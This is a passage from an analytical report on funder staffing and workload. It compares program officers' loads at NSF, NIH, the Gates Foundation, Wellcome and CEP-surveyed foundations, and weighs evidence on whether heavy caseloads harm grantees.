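NSF's leaders also argue that the agency had too many managers. Cheatham said that the layers of management between most employees and the heads of the agency had been cut from five to three. When NSF announced its reorganization, it promised that fewer layers would speed up reviews and awards. Employees, however, alleged in a July 2025 letter that uncertain funding, fear of retaliation and insecure jobs had driven out experienced colleagues and pushed others into early retirement. NSF now wants to hire again, to reach at least the staffing level in the president's fiscal 2026 budget request, but Cheatham did not give a number.

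NSF has also tried to reduce the work in each decision. A December 2025 rule requires two reviews per proposal instead of at least three. The change could have a large effect because NSF used to collect far more reviews than the minimum. In 2019 it gathered 192,000 reviews for 41,000 proposals, or 4.7 each. At two each, the same proposals would need 82,000.

Requiring fewer reviews saves officers time because they have fewer reviewers to recruit, which takes a good deal of time. In 2016, NSF sent out 61,882 formal requests for individual written reviews, about 122 per officer, and a third of them produced no agreement to review. Letting staff write one of the two reviews can add to officers' work. An officer who spent three hours reviewing each of 100 proposals would use 300 hours, a sixth of a working year. The rule helps an overloaded officer only if outside reviewers still do most of the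 reviewing.

NSF also plans to cut its solicitations, the notices that invite proposals on a particular subject, from more than 200 to 100 or fewer. Cheatham said this would reduce the staff's workload and save applicants time working out which notice suits their idea. Dorota Grejner-Brzezińska, a board member, asked whether fewer scientists would receive awards. Brian Stone, NSF's acting head, replied that each solicitation would be broader and that NSF was working on better ways to send proposals to the right staff. In September, Stone said NSF would design each funding opportunity around one purpose, such as discovery or the move from discovery to application.

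Issuing fewer solicitations means staff have fewer notices to write and fewer competitions to run, but it does not by itself reduce the number of proposals. By contrast, the number of proposals fell when Earth Sciences dropped its deadlines. A broad notice could attract more proposals, because more people would qualify. NSF has published no estimate of the staff time it expects to save.

### Awards in 2026

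By mid-September of fiscal 2026, NSF had made 6,200 awards, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). It had obligated $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion. Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, said his contacts at NSF had told him the agency was effectively finished making grants for the year.

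Staff shortages may be one reason for the drop in new grants, but money seems to matter more. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), drawing on a report in *Nature*, attributes the drop mainly to NSF keeping $1 billion of its $8.8 billion budget in a central account that the core grant programs could not use. An NSF employee said that most of it was for a program on major research challenges in fields such as advanced materials and AI. Neal Lane, who led NSF under President Clinton, called holding back so much money in one year unprecedented.

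NSF also had less of its budget left for new projects because it switched to paying grants in full at the start and paid off what it still owed on many older grants. An NSF spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on longer and larger awards, but did not directly answer a question about the withheld money.

The backlog in NSF's grants office was small by comparison, at about 400 awards in late August. Clearing it would have brought the year's total to about 6,100 awards, still 46 percent below the average for 2021 to 2024. Program officers had to submit all their recommendations by August 3, almost two months before the fiscal year ended. The number of proposals still waiting for a recommendation at that point is unknown.

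NSF has not published how many officers remain or how many proposals they received, so the current load per officer has to be estimated. The table starts from the 506 officers of 2016 and assumes 40,000 proposals, slightly fewer than in 2019. Awards and dollars are the totals to mid-September 2026.

| Assumed loss of program officers | Officers | Proposals per officer | New awards per officer | Dollars obligated per officer |
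|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 79 | 12 | $12 million |
| 18 percent | 413 | 97 | 15 | $15 million |
| 35 percent | 329 | 122 | 19 | $19 million |

Even if NSF lost 35 percent of its officers, each one made fewer new awards in 2026 than in 2016, when the average was 23. With that loss, proposals per officer would be 25 percent higher than in 2016. Awards per officer would fall while proposals per officer rose because NSF would have funded only about 16 percent of proposals, so officers would have declined more than five for each one they recommended. If applicants submitted far fewer than 40,000 proposals, perhaps because they had lost confidence in NSF or found fewer solicitations open, the proposal load would be lighter than the table shows.

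The decline also varied widely between fields. In the directorate for mathematical and physical sciences, astronomy awards fell by half and materials research awards by more than 40 percent compared with the 2021 to 2024 average (Zhang 2026, *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*). Physics awards fell by only about 13 percent.

The directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which the White House has proposed to abolish, was hit hardest. By late August it had made 84 new awards, about 11 percent of its usual number, and none in sociology, economics, political science or geography. It had acted on 4,174 proposals in 2016. Even if only a quarter as many arrived in 2026, its officers would have had about 12 proposals for each award.

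## Dollars per staff member at the Gates Foundation and Wellcome

The Gates Foundation mainly funds global health, farming in poorer countries and education in the United States. Wellcome, a London charity, funds health research from its investment returns. Both publish audited accounts, but neither reports its number of program officers there. Readers can therefore calculate giving per staff member but can only estimate giving per program officer.

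### Gates Foundation money per employee

The Gates Foundation paid $7.30 billion to grantees and contractors in 2025, up from $6.97 billion in 2024, and spent another $1.17 billion on its own operations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its *Foundation Fact Sheet* lists 2,215 staff at the end of 2025, so it paid grantees and contractors $3.3 million per employee.

"Grant money" can reasonably be defined in several ways, and the choice changes the answer by nearly a factor of two. The figures below for grants paid and new grants come from the Gates Foundation's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, which also cover its subsidiaries. The lowest figure comes from Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025*, which is based on the foundation's own data.

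| Money counted, 2025 | Amount | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| All spending, including running costs | $8.47 billion | $3.8 million |
| Payments on grants and charitable contracts | $7.30 billion | $3.3 million |
| Payments on grants alone | $6.53 billion | $2.9 million |
| New and amended grants | $5.54 billion | $2.5 million |
| Grants awarded, in Devex's count | $4.5 billion | $2.0 million |

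The audited total for new grants includes amendments to older ones, which may explain part of its distance from Devex's figure.

In 2025 the Gates Foundation paid out about $1 billion more on grants than it newly promised, and what it still owed on grants fell from $8.5 billion to $7.5 billion. Its budget is growing, although a gap like this usually means a funder is shrinking. The gap arose because staff were working through large commitments from earlier years. Since that balance can't keep falling forever, staff will eventually have to approve about $1 billion more in grants each year than they did in 2025 to keep payments level.

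### Estimating the number of program officers

The Gates Foundation's accounts divide pay by function, which is the closest thing to a published count of its program staff. Excluding two research subsidiaries that the accounts also cover, the Gates Medical Research Institute and the crop research company Gates Ag One, 73 percent of pay went to program staff, 10 percent to program support staff and 17 percent to management and administration. If average pay were the same in each group, about 1,600 of the 2,215 employees would work in programs. The true number is probably lower, because senior scientific and policy staff tend to earn more than administrators.

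Program staff also include assistants, analysts, advocates and directors who run no grants of their own. The foundation does not publish how many there are, so the table shows dollars per person running grants for different assumed shares of program staff.

| Share of program staff who run grants | Program officers | Dollars per officer | Grants per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,600 | $4.6 million | 3 |
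| Half | 800 | $9.1 million | 6 |
| A third | 530 | $13.8 million | 9 |

The grants column uses a count from Grantable, a website that compiles foundations' tax filings. Grantable lists 4,974 Gates grants in 2024, worth $6.3 billion, to 2,251 organizations. That total is closer to the $6.1 billion the foundation paid on grants that year than to the $5.6 billion it newly promised, so the count probably includes every grant that received a payment in 2024. This makes it a rough measure of the active portfolio, and larger than the number of new awards.

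Program officers at the Gates Foundation almost certainly oversee fewer grants each than NIH officials do. To match NIH's average of 38.5 active awards per official, the foundation would need to have only about 130 program officers, or 6 percent of its staff, which is implausibly few for an organization with 12 offices and more than 50 program strategies. Dollars per officer are much less certain. Estimates range from a fifth to two thirds of NIH's $21 million, and they differ only because of different guesses about job titles.

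### Large grants to intermediaries

The average Gates grant in Grantable's data was $1.27 million and the median was $500,000, so a minority of large grants accounts for much of the money. Some of the largest go to intermediaries, which use the money to make their own grants or buy goods such as vaccines. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, for instance, pools money from governments and foundations and makes grants to countries. The Gates Foundation paid $304 million toward the Global Fund's core budget in 2025.

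For a contribution like that, foundation staff negotiate the pledge, follow the organization's performance and may help govern it. But a panel of independent experts assesses countries' proposals to the Global Fund, and the Global Fund's employees and local contractors monitor the spending. The foundation's dollars per officer go up because people outside the foundation choose and oversee the recipients.

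Most of the money that clearly works this way is in four budget lines: polio ($749 million), immunization ($474 million), the Global Fund, and other global health agencies and funds ($97 million). Much of the polio and immunization money typically goes through large agencies, such as the World Health Organization and UNICEF, that run campaigns and buy vaccines. The four lines total $1.62 billion, or 22 percent of what the foundation paid to grantees and contractors.

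| Money counted, 2025 | Amount | Per employee | Per officer, if there are 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $7.30 billion | $3.3 million | $9.1 million |
| Without the Global Fund | $7.00 billion | $3.2 million | $8.8 million |
| Without the Global Fund, polio and immunization | $5.78 billion | $2.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Without all four lines | $5.68 billion | $2.6 million | $7.1 million |

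This calculation removes the money but still counts the people who manage it, so it slightly understates dollars per employee. If 5 percent of employees, about 110 people, work on the four lines, they handle $14.8 million each and the remaining staff handle $2.7 million each. That gap would not mean that the 110 work five times as hard or choose five times as well.

Removing the four lines is also an imperfect way to exclude money that goes to intermediaries. Some of the polio money surely pays for ordinary research projects, which should be counted. Other lines that are still counted, such as malaria at $321 million, may include payments to organizations that regrant. A precise answer would require sorting each of the foundation's grants by what the recipient does with the money.

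Large spending lines can also change the ratio from one year to the next. The foundation paid $889 million for polio in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024*, so that line fell by $140 million in a year. That drop alone lowers the money per employee by $63,000, though it may not have changed anyone's workload.

### What else Gates staff do

Much of the foundation's work takes staff time but adds little or nothing to its grant total. In 2025, for example, it made 11 new program-related investments, which are loans, shares and guarantees used for charitable ends. It paid out $133 million on such investments that year, none of which is included in its figure for charitable support. It also took on a new $200 million guarantee. Guarantees of this kind typically commit a funder to cover purchases of health products if expected orders do not come. They can take specialists and lawyers months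 to arrange, and the foundation pays nothing if the orders come.

Contracts raise the foundation's total spending but probably lower its spending per employee. The foundation and its subsidiaries spent $895 million on direct charitable contracts in 2025, and the ratio of $3.3 million per employee includes most of this money. A contract probably takes more staff time per dollar than a grant because the foundation has to specify and supervise the work, while a grantee runs its own project.

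Staff also do a lot of advocacy. The Global Policy and Advocacy division accounted for $364 million in 2025, or 5 percent of the money for grantees and contractors, and the foundation keeps offices in capitals including Washington, Berlin, Delhi and Beijing. If staff persuade a government to spend another $100 million on vaccines, the foundation's dollars per employee do not include that money.

The foundation also develops products itself. The Gates Medical Research Institute, which works on treatments and vaccines for diseases such as malaria and tuberculosis, cost $226 million in 2025, including $63 million in pay. The foundation's total of 2,215 employees probably excludes the institute's staff, though the fact sheet is not explicit. Program staff at the foundation write strategies that determine what it funds for years ahead. Grantable estimates that a quarter of the organizations the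 foundation funded in 2024 were new grantees, which usually take more checking than familiar ones.

### Gates Foundation plans to 2030

In January, the Gates Foundation (2026) announced that it would spend $9 billion a year from now on, ahead of its planned closure at the end of 2045. Its board capped operating costs, which include salaries, travel and buildings, at $1.25 billion a year, about 14 percent of the budget. Operating costs were about 13 percent of spending in 2024, and without a cap the foundation expected them to approach 18 percent by the end of the decade.

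To stay under the cap, the foundation will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 positions by 2030. It will make the cuts gradually, review them every year and leave some open posts unfilled, according to Fortune (2026). The 2,375 figure is a target number of positions, and the foundation employed 2,215 people at the end of 2025. A full cut would leave 1,875 positions, 340 fewer than the number of people it employed then.

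The table assumes that the foundation spends the full $9 billion, that operating costs reach the cap, and that it fills every position.

| Scenario | Money for programs | Employees | Per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $7.30 billion | 2,215 | $3.3 million |
| 2030, full cut of 500 positions | $7.75 billion | 1,875 | $4.1 million |
| 2030, cut of 250 positions | $7.75 billion | 2,125 | $3.6 million |
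| 2030, no cap and no cuts | $7.38 billion | 2,375 | $3.1 million |

A full cut would raise money per employee by 25 percent, but inflation would offset much of that increase if the $9 billion does not rise with prices. At 3 percent annual inflation, $4.1 million in 2030 would buy what $3.6 million bought in 2025, so the real increase would be 8 percent.

New commitments per employee would grow much faster than payments, because staff could no longer rely on old commitments to fill the budget. If grants keep their present share of program money, the foundation would pay out about $6.8 billion in grants a year and would eventually have to approve about that much each year. With 1,875 employees, that is $3.6 million in new grants per person, 45 percent more than in 2025. The extra load on program officers would also depend on which staff leave. If all the cuts fell on support and administrative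 staff, program money per officer would rise by only 6 percent, though officers might have to take on some of the administrative work.

The foundation is also increasing its polio budget, which mostly adds large payments that need few staff. But it is moving money and decisions from Seattle to its regional offices, and the Africa and India offices each became responsible for over 60 percent more spending in 2025. If those offices make smaller grants to local organizations, they will need more people per dollar.

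### Wellcome's staff and grants

Wellcome's *2024 Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2024) shows an average of 2,377 employees in the year to September 2024, but 1,326 of them worked for subsidiaries. The largest subsidiary runs the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genome research center whose scientists spend grants rather than make them. The Trust, the charity that makes the grants, had 1,051 employees, whom Wellcome divides into 445 in direct activities, 559 in support and 47 in investments. The Gates total includes no equivalent investment staff because a separate trust manages the Gates endowment.

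According to its accounts, the Wellcome Trust awarded £1,639 million in grants that year, of which £1,043 million went to outside organizations and the rest to Wellcome's own subsidiaries.

| Grants counted, 2023/24 | Staff counted | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| All awards by the Trust, £1,639 million | Trust, 1,051 | £1.56 million |
| Awards to outsiders, £1,043 million | Trust, 1,051 | £0.99 million |
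| Awards to outsiders, £1,043 million | Direct activities, 445 | £2.3 million |
| Awards to outsiders, £1,043 million | Whole group, 2,377 | £0.44 million |
| Payments to outsiders, £647 million | Trust, 1,051 | £0.62 million |

Wellcome converts £1.9 billion to about $2.5 billion, and at that rate its £0.99 million in new grants per employee is $1.3 million, about half of the Gates Foundation's $2.5 million. The gap in payments per employee is wider, $0.8 million against $2.9 million, because Wellcome promised outsiders 61 percent more that year than it paid them.

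The gap between Wellcome's two totals comes mostly from one award. In 2023/24 the Trust gave £466 million to Wellcome Leap, a US subsidiary that runs its own research programs with a network of more than 150 organizations, after giving it nothing the year before. Leap's own staff will do most of the work of spending the money. The Trust's commitments per employee rose by 19 percent, from £1.31 million to £1.56 million, but without the Leap award they would have fallen by 15 percent, to £1.12 million.

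Outside grants can distort the ratio in the same way. In 2022/23 Wellcome awarded £126 million to the Gates Medical Research Institute, a subsidiary of the Gates Foundation. That was 10 percent of the money Wellcome awarded to outsiders that year.

Wellcome plans to spend £16 billion over ten years, and it spent £5.2 billion in the first three, including £1.9 billion in 2024/25. That leaves about £1.5 billion a year for the other seven, so spending per employee should fall by about a fifth from its 2024/25 level unless Wellcome cuts staff or enlarges the plan.

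### How Wellcome divides the work

In the year to September 2025, Wellcome received 4,289 applications and made 711 awards worth £1.3 billion, according to its *Grant funding data for 2024/25*. At the end of that year, it had 2,723 active grants worth £7.3 billion. Dividing active grants by awards per year, an application of Little's law, implies that the average grant runs for just under four years.

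Most Wellcome awards come from open competitions, and outsiders do much of the judging. For the Discovery Awards, which support research in any field related to health, a subject advisory group first picks a shortlist. Wellcome's *Molecular Mechanisms Discovery Advisory Group* describes one such group, which covers how cells and organisms work. A separate panel of academics then interviews the candidates. Wellcome's *Discovery Award Interview Panel* lists members from universities and institutes in several countries. Staff called funding managers deal with the applicants. Wellcome tells candidates that the interview panels only advise and that its Discovery Research Decision Board makes the decision, usually within three weeks of the interview.

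Wellcome's staff choose a smaller number of awards themselves, either because they see a priority or an opportunity or because the money supports a major partnership. Wellcome does not say how many. About 10 percent of competitive applications succeeded in 2024/25, so 4,289 applications would produce roughly 430 awards, and staff would have selected the other 280 or so. This is a rough upper estimate, because some of the year's awards went to applications from the year before.

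Wellcome doesn't publish how many people handle these grants. If its total staff was the same size as a year earlier, it had 2.6 active grants per employee and 0.7 new awards worth £1.2 million. For the 445 people in direct activities, the figures are 6 active grants and 1.6 new awards worth £2.9 million. That group probably still includes people who don't handle grants, such as those who run Wellcome Collection, a free museum and library with 480,000 visitors a year, and those who work on policy and public engagement. Assuming, purely for illustration, that 200 people ran grants, each would have about 21 applications, 14 active grants and £6.5 million ($8.6 million) in new awards a year.

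At Wellcome, money and workload also moved in opposite directions over the latest two years. Applications rose by 56 percent, from 2,757 in 2023/24 to 4,289 in 2024/25, and awards rose from 615 to 711. The total value of those awards fell from £1.5 billion to £1.3 billion, so the average award shrank from £2.4 million to £1.8 million. Staff numbers were steady, so the value of awards per employee fell by 13 percent while applications per employee rose by about half.

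## Grantees per program officer and the cost of a heavier load

Gates and Wellcome do not publish a count of their program staff, but many other foundations report theirs to the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a US nonprofit that surveys grantees about their funders. CEP's data cover both workload per program employee and grantees' ratings of their funders, so they offer some evidence on whether a heavier load does harm.

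### The load at a typical foundation

The table comes from *The David and Lucile Packard Foundation 2025 Grantee Perception Report*, by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP). It compares Packard, a large Californian funder, with the median of more than 350 funders and with a group of 20 big foundations that includes Packard. Foundations hire CEP to produce these reports and can choose to publish them, as Packard did.

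| Funder | Dollars awarded per program employee | Applications per program employee | Active grants per program employee | Average grant length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard, 2023 | $5.9 million | 14 | 22 | 1.9 years |
| Packard, 2025 | $5.9 million | 14 | 40 | 2.0 years |
| Group of 20 large foundations | $4.3 million | 8 | 22 | 2.6 years |
| Median funder | $2.9 million | 20 | 30 | 2.2 years |

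Packard gave $343 million in 2025. About 58 of its 149 employees, or 39 percent, were program staff, so it gave $5.9 million per program staff member and $2.3 million per employee.

Dividing by total staff instead of program staff can reverse a trend. Between its 2020 and 2025 surveys, Packard's total staff grew from 131 to 149 while its program staff shrank from about 69 to 58. Dollars per program employee rose by 16 percent, while dollars per total employee fell by 14 percent.

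CEP evidently takes the median of each measure separately, so the "median funder" is not a real foundation. A funder with the median giving ($22 million), staff (19) and share of program staff (45 percent) would award $2.6 million per program employee, not the median of $2.9 million. The funders report their own staffing and giving figures, and about a quarter of them last surveyed their grantees before 2020, so the median mixes figures from different years.

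Funders enter the dataset by commissioning a survey, so the dataset probably leaves out many that have little interest in their grantees' opinions. Neither Gates nor Wellcome is in the group of 20, and CEP's report does not name the members of the full dataset. None of CEP's 18 standard comparison groups is for government agencies. The median therefore describes a fairly small private foundation that is interested in its grantees' opinions.

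Packard's increase from 22 to 40 active grants per program employee probably reflects a change in how grants were counted. Its program staff and applications hardly changed, and the number of grantees CEP surveyed fell by 4 percent. Packard invites the applications for 98 percent of its grants, so most of the 14 applications per employee each year presumably succeed. With two-year grants, Little's law then gives about 28 active at any one time. Another 14 would start during the year, for a total of about 42 active at some point in it. The 40 therefore looks like a count over a whole year, while the 22 looks more like a count at a single time.

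"Program employee" is also a broader category than program officer. *Benchmarking Program Officer Roles and Responsibilities* (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, 2017) surveyed program officers directly. CEP picked one at random from each eligible US foundation giving at least $5 million a year, leaving out assistants and vice presidents. Of the 311 people surveyed, 150 replied. About half had 40 or more active grants, including a quarter with 70 or more, and another quarter had 20 or fewer.

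The typical foundation officer therefore oversees about as many grants as the average NIH official but much less money, mostly because the grants are smaller. At CEP's median funder, the median grant totals $124,000, less than a quarter of what NIH pays on an average award in one year.

Foundation staff also turn away fewer applicants. A funder with 30 active grants per employee, lasting 2.2 years, makes about 14 new grants per employee a year. With the median 20 applications per employee, it would approve roughly two thirds, compared with about a quarter at NSF. Application counts leave out the work of finding grantees, though, and the median funder makes 64 percent of its grants by invitation.

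### What grantees lose when staff are stretched

The Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) first reported a cost of heavy loads in 2008. Its surveys had asked grantees what help they received besides money. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Assistance beyond the grant*, which describes CEP's survey of that British funder's grantees, lists 14 kinds of help, including strategic planning advice, introductions to leaders in the field and staff training. CEP's *More Than Money* (2008) reported that most such help did little for grantees, who had a substantially better experience only when the help came in one of two patterns.

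Staff with fewer active grantee relationships provided more of the useful kind of help. *What the Data Tells Us* (Buchanan, 2015) reports that CEP later repeated the analysis on surveys of tens of thousands of grantees of nearly 300 foundations and found the same link. Buchanan, CEP's president, concluded that staff with too many relationships cannot give this help, and added that grantees' experience does not vary linearly with staff numbers.

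He gave no effect size, so a reader cannot tell whether going from 60 grants to 30 would double the share of grantees who get useful help or raise it by two percentage points, or at what load the harm begins. The second analysis used much more data, but the same organization made the same comparison of different foundations. Its result is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that load is the cause.

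A foundation that believes in working closely with grantees will probably hire more staff and give more help. If so, a funder that halved each officer's portfolio without sharing that belief might see little benefit. Officers may also find it easier to help grantees in some fields and places, such as a small region where they know everyone.

Program officers might not use the extra time for this kind of help. When Buteau and colleagues asked officers what they would do with more time for grantees, 60 percent said they would learn about the grantees or build the relationship. Only 28 percent mentioned technical help with strategy, evaluation or building the organization's capacity.

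Funders can also pay people other than program officers to help grantees. The Hartford Foundation for Public Giving, one of the three funders CEP profiled as examples in 2008, made grants to 600 organizations a year with a staff of 50. Bridgespan, a nonprofit consultancy, reports that the foundation paid outside specialists to support more than 140 of those organizations, and that grantees were very pleased.

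This research also measures no outcome except grantees' approval. Bridgespan notes that about a third of foundation leaders and staff say they always follow up on the help they give. Buteau, then CEP's vice president for research, found that only 10 percent of those who do look for evidence that anything changed, or about one in 30 overall. Few funders know whether their advice improved the work, though grantees can judge whether it was useful to them.

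*Staffing for Success* (Mei 2023) reports that CEP found no clear link between caseload and the strength of funders' relationships with grantees, including how responsive staff were. The officers whose grantees rated them best had anywhere from a couple of dozen to nearly 100 active grants. CEP also studied 15 highly rated US funders that each gave $25 million to $40 million a year, with three to 14 program staff and caseloads from under 25 grants to more than 80. Because CEP picked these funders for their high ratings, they show that good relationships are possible under a heavy load, but not how often a heavy load harms them.

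Packard's grantee ratings also held up as its program staff took on more work. Between its 2006 and 2008 surveys, its giving doubled from $150 million to $308 million while total staff fell from 84 to 81. Giving per program employee rose from $3.7 million to $7.7 million, and active grants per program employee rose from 23 to 29. Grantees' rating of its responsiveness rose from 6.26 to 6.41 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of how well it understood their organizations did not change. The median grant shrank slightly, so bigger grants do not explain the better rating.

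The rating fell from 6.52 in 2020 to 6.34 in 2025, while dollars per program employee rose by a more modest 16 percent. But the share of grantees whose main contact had changed in the past six months also rose, from 11 to 23 percent, and Packard was ending some of its funding. Turnover is at least as likely a cause as load. One foundation's history is not enough to settle the question, but comparing a funder with itself over time avoids some of the problems of comparing different funders.

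How program officers spend their time may matter more than how many grants they manage. In 2018 the Ford Foundation, worried about workload, paid CEP to study how its program officers spent their time. According to Mei, they spent more than half of it on internal work such as developing strategy and processing grants. Grantees had a better view of the officers who spent more time on external work. If a foundation with this problem cut each officer's portfolio by a third, the freed time could go to more internal meetings.

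The evidence suggests that program officers with large portfolios can still answer emails promptly and stay on good terms with grantees. Similarly, final reports at NIH were not noticeably later at the institutes with the heaviest loads. But officers with heavy loads probably cannot give grantees intensive help, unless the funder pays someone else to provide it.

### Wilburforce and the small portfolio

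The Wilburforce Foundation, a conservation funder in Seattle, chose to give its program officers lighter loads. *Staffing a Foundation for Impact* (Buchanan, 2015) reports that each officer had fewer active grants and fewer dollars than the median in CEP's dataset, but does not give the numbers. The foundation gave intensive help to an unusually high share of its grantees. Grantees rated it among the very best of the hundreds of funders CEP had surveyed, on measures including its effect on their fields, its influence on public policy and its responsiveness.

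Wilburforce's portfolios are small because it helps its grantees improve. It works in particular places and picks groups for their location and knowledge of the local community, so they are not always the strongest organizations at the start. A funder that could choose freely among established organizations would have less need to give this help.

Paul Beaudet, then the foundation's associate director, gave a second reason. Grantees know much more than the foundation does about conditions where they work, and he argued that long, trusting relationships give staff better information and so lead to better grants. If he is right, counting the help grantees receive understates the value of a light load, because officers also make better grants later. Neither CEP's help measure nor its ratings would capture that benefit directly.

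Wilburforce is a CEP client and gave it $5,000 a year, as Buchanan disclosed. He also chose the example while defending staffed foundations against critics. The ratings are high, but they come from groups that received both money and attention from the foundation. Buchanan does not compare Wilburforce's conservation results with those of a funder that spent less on staff and more on land or lawyers.

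### Large gifts with few staff

Buchanan was answering critics including David Callahan, who runs the news site Inside Philanthropy, and the technology investor Sean Parker. Callahan argued that newer donors had found a better way, making a few large grants with a small staff. On this view, funders should keep spending on program officers low and let strong organizations decide how to use the money.

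Buchanan (2015) doubted that the new foundations were really so lean. *Are the New Big Foundations Lean* compares three Houston foundations, each with more than a billion dollars in assets. The last column divides his payout figures by his staff counts.

| Foundation | Staff, 2015 | Yearly payout | Payout per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 64 years old | 9 | $64 million | $7.1 million |
| Houston Endowment, 78 years old | 26 | $85 million | $3.3 million |
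| Laura and John Arnold, recently established | 34 | $104 million | $3.1 million |

The Arnold Foundation, Callahan's main example, had about the same payout per employee as its old neighbor. It was still hiring and growing fast, and by September 2015 it had already paid out $128.5 million, or $3.8 million per employee. Buchanan argued that many new foundations look lean because they have not finished hiring. *The New York Times* called the Gates Foundation lean in 2002, he noted, and by 2010 it had more than 900 employees.

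Three foundations in one city are too few to support a general rule, and Buchanan admitted that he did not trust CEP's staffing data enough to say whether older foundations have more staff. His comparison also doesn't answer the critics' main point, since Brown paid out more than twice as much per employee as the other two, and the figures don't show that its grants were worse.

The best evidence on that point comes from MacKenzie Scott, who has given away much of her Amazon fortune in large, unrestricted gifts. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025), the last report of a three-year CEP study, puts her giving at more than $19 billion to more than 2,000 organizations in five years. The median gift in the study was $5 million, about 40 times the median grant at the staffed foundations in CEP's data.

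Someone who could investigate and approve ten organizations a year would direct $50 million if each received Scott's median gift, and $1.2 million if each received the foundations' median grant. The study does not report how many people worked on Scott's gifts, so we don't know how much money each person directed.

### What the study of Scott's gifts shows

In June 2024 CEP surveyed 1,894 of the organizations that had received gifts, and 813 replied. CEP and the accounting firm BDO also examined recipients' tax filings from the year before the gift to two years after it. They compared these with the filings of up to 1,666 nonprofits that had not received a gift, matched by budget, field and sources of income.

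Seventy percent of recipients said the gift had significantly strengthened their ability to achieve their mission, or would do so, and another 23 percent said it had strengthened it moderately or would. Nearly 90 percent reported no negative consequences, and 20 organizations, or 2 percent, described a major challenge with the gift.

The median organization that received its gift from Scott in 2020 had spent only 60 percent of it by mid-2024. In a separate CEP survey of 243 foundation leaders, 62 percent named a financial cliff as a drawback of Scott's approach, meaning that a grantee expands on a big gift and cannot pay its bills when the money runs out. Only 7 percent of her recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs.

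The tax filings are consistent with the survey. Two years after the gift, the median recipient had increased its expenses by nearly 50 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the matched group, and had twice as many months of spending in reserve.

These results are good evidence that established nonprofits can absorb a gift worth most of a year's budget. They are weaker evidence that funders can skip oversight, because no organization in the comparison group received a gift. Much of the difference in the tax filings is what one would expect from the money alone, and a group that received $5 million with quarterly reports and an attentive program officer might have done as well or better.

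Some of it may also come from how Scott's team chose recipients. The team looked for stable finances, a record of several years, evidence of results and experienced leaders. CEP matched the comparison group on size, field and income but not on these qualities, so the recipients might have grown faster even without the gifts. The periods for the two groups also do not match exactly, since CEP followed each recipient from its own gift but used 2020 to 2023 for the whole comparison group.

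Scott relied on the team's research to scrutinize grantees before funding them, but she required no application, placed no restrictions on spending and asked for almost no reporting. The study therefore provides evidence about how much work an officer must do after making a grant, but almost none about how much checking the officer can skip beforehand.

Oversight is mainly meant to catch misuse of money, and a survey of leaders is a poor way to find it, because a leader who had wasted a gift would have little reason to reply. CEP says it could not test whether organizations with problems answered less often. If a tenth of the 1,081 organizations that did not answer had major problems, the true rate would be about 7 percent instead of 2 percent.

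CEP itself received $10 million from Scott. It paid for the study with other donors' money, left itself out of the survey and published its methods in detail. Even so, both the researchers and the people they surveyed had reason to think well of Scott.

The study also has little evidence on results. Thirty-two percent of recipients said they were collecting no information on how the gift affected the people they serve. The most common way of tracking this was counting clients, and only 2 percent were running a randomized trial. One foundation leader told CEP that giving without reports means missing a chance to learn what works. The missed learning mostly affects the donor's later decisions, so a survey of recipients would not capture it.

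Scott's recipients were large, with a median budget of $7 million and 50 staff. Organizations with budgets under $2.8 million reported no more trouble than the rest, which is some evidence against the common fear that small nonprofits cannot handle big gifts. But even the smallest in the study spent $250,000 a year, and Scott's team had looked for track records of several years. A funder that backs new groups with no record cannot assume these results apply to its grantees, which look more like the ones Wilburforce chose to help.

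### Mixing light and heavy oversight

A funder can use both approaches in one portfolio. The Kellogg School of Management's *Ideas in Action* recommends less paperwork for smaller or less strategic grants so that staff can work closely with the few that matter most. Suppose an officer with 1,800 working hours has 40 grants and spends 45 hours on each. Cutting 30 of them to 15 hours each would leave 135 hours for each of the other ten, with no change in the number of grants or the budget.

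The Commonwealth Fund, a New York health care foundation, cut its paperwork in response to a 2021 CEP survey of its grantees. The 104 of 181 grantees who replied rated it below its peers on responsiveness and clarity, and they spent more time on applications and reports than other funders' grantees did. The Fund dropped many interim reports, which also left its staff with fewer to read. It also began accepting some updates by phone or email and making two payments instead of three on grants of up to a year. Its summary of the survey doesn't include caseloads, so it is unclear whether stretched staff caused the low ratings.

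## Support staff and outside reviewers

Workload figures for program officers leave out most of the people who work on the same grants. Other employees negotiate budgets, run review panels, write the rules and maintain the computer systems, and thousands of outside scientists read the applications. A funder that gives each officer NIH's 38 awards or NSF's 100 proposals without this support leaves the officer to do several of these jobs as well.

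### Grants managers

NIH had 497 grants management staff in fiscal 2023, according to GAO, or one for every 3.4 program officials. Each handled an average of 131 awards and $72 million of that year's funding. That is about 14 hours per award in an 1,800-hour work year, compared with 47 for a program official. NIH counted these staff directly, so their number is more reliable than its estimate of program officials.

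From 2014 to 2020, NIH's awards grew by 22 percent, but it kept between 404 and 418 grants managers, the staff who handle the money. Their average load rose from 121 awards to 150, then fell to 131 after NIH added 87 more of them in three years. The load on program officials rose only from 35.7 to 38.0 awards between 2014 and 2020. Most of the added load therefore fell on grants managers, and a ratio of awards to program officers doesn't show this.

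A grants manager can handle more than three times as many awards as a program official because the checks are similar from one award to the next. Staff work through an electronic checklist, and since November 2023 NIH's grants system has also alerted them when a recipient is barred from receiving federal money or has bad audit results.

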